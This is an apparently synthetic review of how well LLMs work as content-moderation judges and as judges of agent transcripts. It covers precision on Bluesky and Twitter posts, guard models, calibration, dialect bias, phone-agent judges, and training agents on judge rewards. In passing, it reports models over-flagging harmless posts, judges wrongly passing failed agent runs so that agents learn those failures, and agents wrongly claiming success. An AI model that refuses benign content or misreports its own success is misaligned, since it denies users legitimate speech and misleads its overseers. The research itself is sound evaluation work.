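Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists online because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. Their figures support this well for English and German but less well for Arabic. Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, partly because the software ranks Arabic tweets less accurately.

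### Newer models on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on posts from Bluesky. The models saw both text and images and received the full policy. One set was a random sample of 1,000 posts, and another was 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled harmful or sensitive.

| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, already moderated posts |
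|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Bluesky's own service | 100% | 12% | 0.22 | 0.91 |

On random posts, every model found far more violations than Bluesky's service did, but at least 45% of each model's flags were wrong. Only 27 of the random posts were unsafe. Gemini found about 18 of them, which is compatible with a true recall from about 48% to 81%. With so few unsafe posts, the four models could easily rank differently in another random sample.

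The researchers also collected 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not moderated but that closely resembled ones it had. Human annotators judged about 35% of these unsafe. The models found 84% to 88% of the unsafe posts, and 72% to 80% of their flags were correct. An LLM could therefore help a platform find missed violations among posts that resemble known ones.

### Why curated benchmarks flatter judges

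The F1 of 0.92 on already moderated posts is only slightly higher than the 0.91 a judge would score by flagging every post, because people had judged 84% of those posts unsafe. On the random posts, flagging everything would score about 0.05.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the Twitter project, tested the same models on three kinds of data to measure how much the choice of test material matters. It compared their average precision, which measures how well a model's scores rank hateful posts above the rest. The average across models and languages was 87.2% on short sentences written to test known difficulties, 40% on academic hate speech datasets, and 9.4% on a random sample of tweets. In English, Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM, scored 88.5%, 38.8% and 4.6% respectively.

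Part of this drop is arithmetic, because rarer violations lower average precision just as they lower precision. A random ranking gets an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, which was about 0.7% in the tweets, so 9.4% is still far better than chance. (The later study's estimate of 0.29% follows Twitter's policy, while *HateDay* used its own definition and counted many attacks on political groups.)

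The rest of the drop comes from differences in content. Offensive tweets are the hardest to tell from hateful ones, and they outnumbered hateful tweets by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Academic datasets also focus on different target groups from the ones Twitter users attacked most often. Benchmarks made from posts that a platform has already caught are also biased, because they leave out the violations that were hardest for its system to detect.

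Curated tests of difficult cases can also make a judge look worse than it is. Gemini's precision of 55% on random Bluesky posts corresponds to about 15 wrongful flags among 973 permitted posts, or 1.5%. None of the models flagged any of a further 1,000 posts from verified organisations.

### General models and guard models on the same items

Curated tests are still useful for comparing models, as long as every model gets the same items. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, took about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, with harmful and harmless items in roughly equal numbers. Six general-purpose LLMs, four guard models and three reference models decided whether to flag each one. The general models and two of the reference models made very different errors:

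| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 26% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (reference) | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (reference) | 6% | 25% |

Llama flagged nearly everything, including a person's statement that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo did not flag a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

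These tendencies were mostly stable. Repeating the test with different random seeds hardly changed the error rates, and rewording the instruction preserved the direction of error in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But the models answered by choosing option A or B, and when Hu swapped the two letters, the direction reversed in four combinations, all involving Gemma or OLMo. Some of these two models' apparent strictness or leniency is therefore a preference for one letter.

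Each of the four guard models flagged fewer harmless items than the general models' average. Two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed many harmful items (34.5% and 50.2%). ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were harms it was not built to detect. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard's F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for its base model.

Hu also measured calibration. The six general models had an average confidence of 94% but were right only 74% of the time. A standard correction called *temperature scaling* reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It moves all of a model's confidence scores towards 50% by an amount fitted on labelled examples. The order of the scores stays the same, so a platform that sends the least certain verdicts to people first would still send the same ones.

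What matters for human review is whether the errors are concentrated among the least confident verdicts. When Hu set aside the less confident half of each model's verdicts, the average error rate on the remaining half was 15%, compared with 26% on all items. Results varied by model:

- Qwen 2.5 32B's error rate fell from 14% to 4%.
- Gemma's fell from 17% to 8%.
- OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, although its calibration error was among the lowest.

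A platform that checked only calibration might therefore choose a model whose confident verdicts are often wrong.

In Hu's calculations, OLMo is the best choice when at most 5% of items are harmful and missed violations and wrongful flags are weighted equally. This result reflects the equal weighting more than OLMo's performance. If 5% of items are harmful, OLMo errs on about 12% of all items, while a model that never flags anything errs on 5%. A platform that wants to find rare violations has to treat a missed violation as much worse than a wrongful flag.

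Most of the models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. All the items are in English, and many are prompts to chatbots or descriptions of moral choices rather than social media posts. The study is better evidence of differences in models' tendencies than of a current judge's error rate on a platform.

### Following a written policy

Hu's models applied a general idea of harm, but a platform needs a judge that follows its own rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues built a small model called CoPE for this purpose. They trained it on policies that contradicted each other, so that the same post broke one policy and complied with another. The model could get the right answers only by reading the policy it received, and not by learning what hate speech usually looks like. They then tested it on policies and posts that it had not seen in training:

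| Type of content | CoPE precision / recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o precision / recall | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% / 93% | 0.91 | 97% / 78% | 0.87 |
| Toxic speech | 93% / 87% | 0.90 | 64% / 89% | 0.75 |
| Sexual content | 96% / 83% | 0.89 | 95% / 72% | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 83% / 93% | 0.88 | 84% / 93% | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 69% / 78% | 0.73 | 100% / 17% | 0.30 |

CoPE has 9 billion parameters and can run on a single consumer graphics card, so it is far cheaper than GPT-4o. It performed worst on harassment, and the researchers do not know whether the cause was inconsistent data or the difficulty of the task.

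CoPE's advantage may be smaller than these scores suggest. Chakrabarti and colleagues labelled most of their data with a tool based on GPT-4. The tool applied two differently worded versions of each policy, and people reviewed only the posts on which the two results differed. If the tool made the same mistake under both wordings, the mistake stayed in the data as the correct label. On Ethos, an outside hate speech benchmark, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 0.84, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.83. The paper's two lead authors work at Zentropi, the company that makes CoPE. The team tested only in English and used only policies clear enough for readers to agree on. They left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

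Each Reddit community writes its own rules. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 communities and compared its decisions with those of the communities' human moderators. On test sets where moderators had removed half the comments, its median accuracy was 64%, with 83% precision and 40% recall. Accuracy was 82% in a community about films but 38% in one where people ask scientists questions, because moderators there often need expert knowledge.

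GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the study also found a problem that could affect any hosted model. When OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-3.5 with the next, median recall fell from 63% to 40% and precision rose from 75% to 83% with the same prompts and comments. A platform that had tested the old version would have started missing many more violations without changing anything.

Newer models still often misjudge whether comments break Reddit's rules. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, report results on PluRule, a benchmark of paired comments in which one comment breaks a community rule and the other complies. A model must name the broken rule to be correct on a violation. Always answering "no rules broken" scores 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when it saw only the comment, and 57.7% with the most helpful context. Some of the errors may be due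 to wrong reference labels, since the comments that stay up include ones moderators never saw as well as ones they approved.

### Adding past decisions to the prompt

An LLM judge's prompt can include past decisions on similar posts to help it interpret the written rules. Mazzoni and Failla tested this with two fast models, Jev and Laya. Both are *System One models*, which read instructions in ordinary language and return a choice and a probability without writing out any reasoning.

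Past decisions helped Jev with every set of rules. On a benchmark of Facebook's hate speech policy, which has 41 rules, adding five similar past decisions to the written policy raised Jev's accuracy in picking the exact rule from 29.4% to 51.6%. On PluRule, the same change raised its accuracy from 48.4% to 53.6%, which is still close to the 50% it would score by never finding a violation. Laya was weaker than Jev, and past decisions often made it flag more posts without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

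Jev did best on the Bluesky posts from Majumdar and colleagues, with text descriptions in place of the images. It labelled 86.7% of them correctly when given similar posts with their correct labels as examples. Almost 30% of the posts were unsafe, so labelling every post safe would have scored about 70%. The examples may have been unusually helpful because they came from the same collection, in which many of the safe posts came from just 194 organisations.

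Jev's confidence scores were also more useful than Laya's. If a platform accepted only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8, Jev would handle 71.9% of the Bluesky posts and get 94.3% of those right. Laya would handle 19.2% and get 63.4% of those right, slightly below its accuracy on all posts. On PluRule, even Jev's confident verdicts were right only 67.6% of the time, so a threshold that works on one platform may be unsafe on another.

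*External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) used data from a working moderation system that protects an LLM service rather than a social network and sorts content into a detailed hierarchy of risk categories. On 1,500 labelled items, a small Qwen model chose the exact category 46.7% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 69.4% with a fixed summary of past experience, and to 82.1% with ten items of past experience chosen for their relevance to each request. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 67.6% to 90.4% with the same method.

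Past experience helped less in deciding whether to flag an item at all. Qwen wrongly flagged 6.4% of harmless items without it, 5.2% with the fixed summary and 7.1% with the selected items. The difference between the last two is only about 11 items out of 566. The mix of items does not match live traffic. An LLM also proposed the labels before three people checked them, which may have biased the labels towards those LLMs tend to give.

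The two studies suggest that past decisions mainly help a judge choose between similar rules. They raised Jev's accuracy on the Facebook policy by 22 points when it had to identify the exact rule a post broke, but by only about 5 when it had to decide whether the post broke any rule. Majumdar and colleagues mainly tested whether a judge could tell safe posts from unsafe ones, and Gemini did about equally well with examples of past decisions (an F1 of 0.59) and with the written policy (0.60). Using the examples took about three times as much time and money. A platform that has to tell users which rule they broke would gain more from past decisions than one that only removes posts.

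### Offensive language and quotation

The models' most common serious mistake on Twitter was treating rude posts as hateful. When Tonneau and colleagues examined the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score, they found that 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem, because insults and profanity scored as high as real hate.

The models also frequently mistook quotation for endorsement. *HateDay* gives the example of a tweet that asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. People who report abuse or argue against it often need to repeat the words, so this error affects some of the users the policy is supposed to protect.

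Other high-scoring tweets were impossible to judge without context. Many were replies that might have been hateful, depending on what they were replying to. Some differed from a hostile statement by only a letter or two, such as a complaint about emigration rather than immigration.

These examples come from older classifiers, but LLMs have related weaknesses. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored well against the original labels of four datasets. When the researchers tested moderation criteria separately, the models produced mostly false positives on one criterion because they overreacted to surface features of the text. The labels for the separate criteria had only limited human checking, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

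The Bluesky study found a similar disagreement over rudeness between two LLMs. Gemma 4 often labelled posts rude that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. In these cases, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. Both models had the whole policy, so giving a judge more of the rules does not settle how much weight it should give each one.

### Languages and dialects

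Moderation models work worse in some languages than in others. In *HateDay*, the best model for each language had an average precision of 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. French and Spanish tweets were easier to rank than English ones, even though English has the most training data.

Average precision also differed widely between countries that share a language. It was 42.9% on English-language tweets from India and 9.1% on those from Kenya. Some of this gap arises because 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.2% of the Kenyan ones. Whatever the cause, reviewers would have to read more permitted tweets from Kenya than from India to find each hateful one.

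For dialects, the main risk is wrongful flags, and the evidence concerns African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research from 2019 in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive. Another 2019 study found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used toxicity classifier still scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than Standard American English on average.

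Words for identities can have the same effect. If a word for a minority appears mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reviews another study, in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Human labels can hide this kind of bias. The same review describes research in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A judge that always agreed with those annotators would have perfect measured accuracy but would treat speakers of the dialect unfairly.

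These dialect results all concern older classifiers. An LLM judge might do better because it can consider more context, or it might have learned the same associations from its training data. Hu does not report errors by dialect or social group, and Chakrabarti and colleagues had not systematically tested CoPE for such differences. A platform could test its own judge by taking a random sample of posts in each dialect, having annotators who know the dialect decide which are permitted, and comparing how often the judge flags the permitted posts.

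## Tests of transcript judges against human labels

Agent runs both succeed and fail often enough that researchers can test a judge without reading thousands of irrelevant cases. But the runs are hard to judge, because a judge may have to find one wrong tap among dozens of screenshots or notice that the agent never saved a file.

*AgentRewardBench*, an early large test by Lù and colleagues, compared the verdicts of 12 judges (three designs, each on four underlying models) with experts' labels for 1,302 runs from five benchmarks for agents that use websites. According to Wang and colleagues, these judges worked from the final state of the browser and, in some cases, the agent's thoughts and actions. Later studies have tested judges on runs in which agents use phones or desktop computers, or make tool calls.

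### Thirty judges of phone agents

Wang and colleagues built MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 runs in which four agents attempted 289 tasks on simulated Android phones. The tasks come from six existing benchmarks and involve 59 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run, and 53% of the final labels were successes. The team then ran 30 judges, pairing each of six judging methods with each of five backbone models from 2025.

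| Method | What the judge sees | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 84.9% (GLM-4.6V) | 90.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| SPA-Bench | Every screenshot, with taps marked | 80.1% (Qwen2.5-VL) | 90.6% (GPT-5-mini) |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, screen elements, summary of steps | 82.8% (GPT-5-mini) | 89.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
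| AndroidArena | Mainly a text list of actions and screen elements | 79.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 88.2% (GPT-5-mini) |
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and screen elements | 76.4% (GPT-5-mini) | 83.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against a list of sub-goals | 78.1% (GPT-5-mini) | 83.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

The researchers wrote the simple baseline themselves. It was the most accurate method on three of the five backbone models and within 1.2 points of the best on the other two. It was significantly more accurate in 15 of 25 comparisons with other methods on the same backbone, and significantly less accurate in none. SPA-Bench's method matched its accuracy on GPT-5-mini but used six times as many tokens.

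With GPT-5-mini, the baseline scored 83.8% from the last screenshot alone and 90.8% from up to 48. Only 1.3% of the runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the judge nearly always saw all of them. Shrinking the screenshots to fit more in did not help. With the total image size held constant, the baseline scored 86.7% from 192 tiny screenshots.

The prompt also mattered. With GPT-5-mini, A3's final-state method scored 76.4%, 7 points below the baseline, even though both used the same last screenshot and A3 added a list of the elements on it. Across all 30 judges, the choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of backbone model explained 21%. Without the two A3 methods, the choice of method explained 11% and the choice of model 49%. A developer who already has a reasonable prompt would therefore probably gain more from a better model than from a more elaborate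 procedure.

The best judge's accuracy of 90.9% is not directly comparable with the 88.4% agreement between annotators. The judge was compared with labels that people had settled by discussion, while the annotators were compared with one another. If two annotators disagree on 11.6% of runs and each one's label is chosen in half of those cases, each agrees with the final labels on about 94% of runs. By that estimate, the best judge is a few points less accurate than a single annotator.

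A judge chosen for its accuracy on some phone benchmarks usually did well on another. The most accurate judge on five of the six benchmarks scored an average of 2.2 points below the best judge on the sixth. WebJudge-7B, a small model trained to judge web agents, scored 76.3% on the phone runs, lower than any of the 30 judges. Its size may explain this as much as its training, because the AgentRewardBench method was also made for web agents and was the most accurate method on two backbone models.

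The judges' stated confidence would not have helped people decide which verdicts to check. Asked by the baseline prompt for high, medium or low confidence, the judge answered "high" for at least 95% of verdicts on every backbone and never answered "low", although 9% to 15% of the verdicts were wrong. The number of methods that passed a run was more informative. With GPT-5-mini, accepting runs that at least three of the six methods passed gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring at least five raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

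The baseline also gave inconsistent verdicts when the researchers applied it three times to the same 100 runs. Its verdict changed on six runs with GPT-5-mini and on four with Gemini 3 Flash.

### Runs that nearly every method got wrong

To find out why judges fail, Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five older methods got wrong. They did this separately for two backbones, whose errors went in opposite directions:

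| Backbone | Successes that the judges failed | Failures that the judges passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7 | 71 |

GPT-5-mini most often went wrong by relying too much on the last screenshot. In one run, the agent created a folder as instructed and then opened a different location. The final screen no longer showed the folder, so the judges marked the run as a failure. In another, the agent added songs to a playing queue but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the result. Showing the judge more screenshots can correct the first kind of mistake but not the second, which requires checking the phone itself.

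Some of GPT-5-mini's errors are debatable. For example, the benchmark counts the task "Start chatting in message" as done when the agent opens a new conversation. The judges interpreted the instruction as requiring the agent to send a message, which is reasonable.

Qwen's errors are harder to defend. In 27 cases the judges ignored a condition in the task, for example by accepting any parking lot when the user had asked for the nearest. In another 27 they accepted unfinished work, such as a note that the agent had typed but not saved. In 17 they accepted a screen that merely looked like the right one.

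Only 22 runs were on both lists. Changing the backbone would therefore correct many of these errors, while changing only the method would correct few.

However, whether a backbone is strict or lenient can depend on the prompt. GPT-5-mini looks strict in this analysis, which left out the simple baseline. With the baseline prompt, it was lenient: its precision of 88.3% and recall of 95.1% imply that it passed about 62 failures and failed only 24 successes. Developers therefore have to measure the direction of error for the prompt and model they use together.

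### The effect on agent rankings

Benchmarks are used largely to compare agents. Wang and colleagues counted each combination of four models and six benchmarks as a separate agent, then ranked the 24 agents by success rate, first using the human labels and then using each judge's verdicts. The most accurate judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The lowest correlation was 0.69. The choice of judge could shift an agent by up to 13 places.

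Two judges with similar accuracy show that the kind of error matters:

- **SPA-Bench's method on Qwen** was 80.1% accurate and very lenient. Its precision and recall imply that it passed about 71% of runs, when 53% had succeeded. Its ranking still correlated with the human one at 0.92.
- **AndroidArena's method on Claude Sonnet 4.5** was 79.0% accurate and very strict, passing about 39% of runs. Its ranking had the correlation of 0.69.

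A judge that is lenient towards every agent raises all the scores and largely preserves their order. The strict judge probably marked some agents' successes as failures more often than others', and such uneven errors can reverse a ranking.

Across the 30 judges, F1 was the best predictor of how accurately a judge ranked the agents, with a correlation of 0.90. Precision, which Lù and colleagues had used as their main measure, had a correlation of 0.00. Many of the judges with the highest precision achieved it by marking many successful runs as failures. These correlations are somewhat uncertain because the researchers measured the judges' quality and their rankings on the same runs, and each of the 24 agents had only 19 to 67 runs.

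### Training an agent on a judge's verdicts

Precision may matter more when developers use a judge for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If the judge passes a failed run, the agent learns to repeat the failure.

Wang and colleagues trained four versions of a small phone agent, each with a different source of reward. One was rewarded by a program that inspects the phone's state after each task, and the other three by the baseline judge running on different backbone models. The researchers then used the same program to measure how often each trained agent succeeded.

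| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Agent's success, easy tasks | Agent's success, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Agents trained with more accurate rewards succeeded more often. The program's lead is probably exaggerated, since the program also graded the agent it trained in the final test. Even the program disagreed with the human labels on about one run in 19.

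GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges, but GPT-5.2 wrongly passed fewer failures, and the agent trained on its verdicts did slightly better. That fits the idea that wrongful passes do more damage in training than wrongful fails. But the agents' success rates in this comparison come from the best version of each agent saved during training. At the end of training, both agents succeeded on 25.9% of the full set of tasks. The reported computing time also implies only one training run for each source of reward, so chance could explain differences of two or three points.

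### Judging long computer runs step by step

A verdict on the whole run does not reveal where an agent went wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, tested whether a judge could find out. Their benchmark has 305 desktop computer tasks, which they divided into an average of 9.2 subgoals. Each subgoal depends on the earlier ones. For every step of a run, the judge had to answer four questions, and annotators who spent 5 to 20 hours on each task had answered the same ones. The most capable judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting:

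| Question about each step | Judge | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal possible here? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The scores are macro-F1, an average of separate F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a judge cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. Each question counts only on steps where the judge answered the previous one correctly, so the later scores are higher than they would be on all steps. But the judge also came close to human performance on a simpler measure, getting the final status right for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for humans.

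The judge's main weakness was recognising impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that does not exist. Human annotators marked subgoals as impossible in 15.3% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting, so more reasoning made the problem worse. OSWorld-Pro suggests that the question is partly subjective, because an option may be in a submenu that nobody has opened yet, but the human annotators agreed on it well, with a kappa of 0.847. A developer who relied on this judge to explain failures could blame an agent for faults in its environment.

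Judging the benchmark with GPT-5.6 Sol at this setting cost about $250. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, cost about $15 and scored almost as well on completion (93.3) but only 52.8 on progress. The team could not test other companies' models because requests with hundreds of screenshots exceeded those models' limits. If a developer only needs to know whether the agent finished, the phone results suggest that a cheap judge with small screenshots may be enough.

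### Benchmark makers' checks of their own judges

Some benchmark makers now compare their judge's verdicts with human labels on about 100 runs before they rely on its scores. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of tasks on a simulated iPhone. People labelled 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and the judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, agreed with them on 89%, with a kappa of 0.77.

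The researchers then tried five other judges on the same runs. Four had kappas between 0.67 and 0.79. The fifth, GPT-5.4, is the larger version of the model they had chosen, and its kappa was 0.51. It failed 27 runs that people had passed and passed only one that people had failed. Based on the error counts, people had passed 52 runs, so GPT-5.4 rejected about half of them.

GPT-5.4 was also the strictest judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that read images and call software tools. Three annotators labelled 100 runs by several agents and, by majority vote, counted 44 as successes and 56 as failures.

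| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Failures passed (of 56) | Successes failed (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 2 | 18 |

The two studies used different tasks, prompts and agents, so GPT-5.4's strictness is unlikely to be the result of one particular setup. Its results also show that a stronger model is not necessarily a better judge.

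Ma and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge because they would rather underestimate agents than overestimate them. This choice affects their main finding, that even the best agent succeeds on fewer than half of the tasks. That agent's success rate was 48.8% according to Sonnet, but 53.5% according to Gemini and 58.5% according to Qwen. Correcting Sonnet's figure for its measured error rates would raise it to about 65%, although that estimate is very uncertain because there are only 100 labelled runs.

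The highest agreement was in *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of phone tasks in which the user leaves out details that the agent must infer or ask about. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with human labels on 97 of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.94. It is a newer model than the judges in the other two studies, but it also had an easier job because it was given a profile of the user and the missing details. For example, when a user asks the agent to repay a friend for a concert ticket, the judge's input includes the right answer, $85 to Theo Nguyen. Only one person labelled each run, so the study does not show how often people would have agreed with each other.

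### Single criteria and overall success

All three benchmarks break success into narrower criteria, which should be easier to judge. To decide whether an agent completed a task, a judge has to work out what the task required, find evidence for each part, and decide whether any shortfall matters. A criterion such as "the agent booked a table for 7 pm" already states the requirement, and a single screenshot may be enough to prove it was met. Qwen's most common errors on the phone runs, overlooked conditions and unfinished work, are the kind that a checklist should prevent.

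Jang and colleagues found that their judge's accuracy depended on the type of criterion. The judge made no errors on 27 criteria about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, though with so few cases the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. It was wrong on 15.1% of criteria about whether the agent had reported information correctly. People also have more room to disagree about whether those criteria were met.

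Across all criteria, though, agreement was slightly lower than on overall success. In *iOSWorld*, it was 86% (kappa 0.69) across all criteria and 89% (kappa 0.77) on overall success. In *iPrefBench*, the corresponding figures were 95.7% (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% (kappa 0.94).

This happens because an overall verdict can be right even when some of the judgments behind it are wrong. If a run breaks three criteria and the judge detects only two, the judge still correctly fails the run. Ning and colleagues checked 100 runs with about 500 criteria in total. The judge got roughly 21 criteria wrong but only three overall verdicts. Most of the errors must have been in runs that failed for some other reason, or have occurred together in the same run. If the errors had been spread at random, about one in five successful runs with five criteria would have contained one, and a single error is enough to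 fail a successful run.

The same judge could therefore become less accurate as agents improve, because other failures hide fewer of its errors when most runs meet every criterion. Narrow criteria are still useful because they show a human reviewer which part of a verdict to check.

Splitting a task into criteria also fails if the criteria are poor or the rule for combining them is too strict. In A3's essential-states method, an LLM writes the sub-goals, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. With GPT-5-mini, this method rejected 36% of successful runs. Passing runs that met at least 80% of the sub-goals raised its accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%. In *iOSWorld* and *iPrefBench*, by contrast, people reviewed the criteria and did the tasks themselves to check that the tasks were possible.

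Showing a judge less evidence at a time can cause errors too. Jang and colleagues tested a version of their judge that looked at each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any step seemed to meet it. Each step gave the judge another chance to make a mistake in the agent's favour. This version wrongly passed 188 of 1,094 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that saw the whole run, and its kappa on overall success was 0.61 rather than 0.77.

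### How much 100 labelled runs can show

An agreement rate from 100 runs has a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence intervals for the main figures in *MM-ToolSandBox* and *iPrefBench* are roughly:

| Result | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 agrees with people | 86 of 100 | 78% to 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes a failure | 2 of 56 | 1% to 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails a success | 12 of 44 | 16% to 42% |
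| Claude Sonnet 5 agrees with people | 97 of 100 | 92% to 99% |

These results are enough to show that a judge is much better than chance and that Sonnet 4.5 is too strict, but not that Qwen's 87% is really better than Sonnet's 86%, a difference of one run. Having 500 criteria instead of 100 verdicts helps less than it seems, because criteria from the same run are judged from the same screenshots and often with the same misunderstanding.

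The 100 runs in *MM-ToolSandBox* came from five agent versions, with 20 runs each. Each version had about 11 failures on average, far too few to tell whether the judge is more lenient towards one of them, which would make comparisons between agents unfair.

Jang and colleagues found signs that agreement varies between agents. Their judge agreed with people on 89% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, 81% of GPT-5.4 Mini's and 75% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The last two figures come from only 32 runs each, and the interval around 75% is about 58% to 87%. The labels for these extra runs may also have been less reliable, because the annotators did not go through the calibration used for the first set.

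Small samples give the weakest evidence about rare faults because they contain few of them. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, an LLM plays the user who talks to the agent, and a second judge checks that this simulated user behaves plausibly. An annotator found 10 faulty simulations in 100 runs, and the judge missed six of them. The judge agreed with the annotator on 77% of runs, less than the 90% it would have achieved by approving every run, and its kappa was 0.14.

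Researchers also tend to overstate a judge's accuracy when they measure it on the same runs they used to choose the judge, because the judge that scores best on those runs does so partly by chance. Ma and colleagues used their agreement study to help choose Sonnet. A second labelled set, not used in that choice, would give a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

### Changing the order, length or language

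Agreement rates measure how often a judge is wrong, but not why. To find the cause, researchers can change one feature of the material that should not affect the verdict and see whether the verdict changes.

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, applied this approach to pairs of text answers. The test starts with a good answer and makes a worse copy, for example by deleting sentences, altering numbers or adding repetition. The original should always win, so nobody has to label the pairs. The judge sees each pair twice, with the two answers in opposite positions. KC tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in four languages:

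| Language | Chose the original | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 17.5% |

Swapping the order of the answers changed at least a third of the verdicts in every language. The original's win rate differed by less than 10 percentage points between the two orders, so most of the reversals cancelled out and the judge did not consistently favour one position. Averaging over many pairs would hide this instability, but it would affect anyone who relied on a single verdict.

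There is less evidence on length. KC used only 10 original answers per language, and each percentage in the last column represents 40 verdicts. The judge preferred the padded copy three times in English and ten times in Hindi. Some of the other alterations may also have changed nothing, such as altering the numbers in an answer that contains none, and the judge would then have had no right choice.

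Larger and newer models may be less prone to these biases. KC cites earlier research in which moving an answer from one position to the other changed its win rate by up to 25 points, but that research also tested older models. The studies of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and the other 2026 judges above did not vary order, length or language, so they do not show whether newer models still have these biases. Order is less of a problem when a judge scores one transcript at a time, as all of those judges did. It matters when a developer asks a judge which of two runs is better, and running each comparison in both orders is a simple precaution.

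### The agent's own account and corrupted tool calls

A judge that believes an agent's commentary on its own work will give a confident agent better scores than it deserves.

Wang and colleagues tested how adding the agent's written reasoning affected judges that saw three screenshots per run. GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.9%, and Qwen's stayed at 84.0%. The researchers did not report separate results for runs in which the agent wrongly claimed success, where its reasoning would be most likely to mislead a judge.

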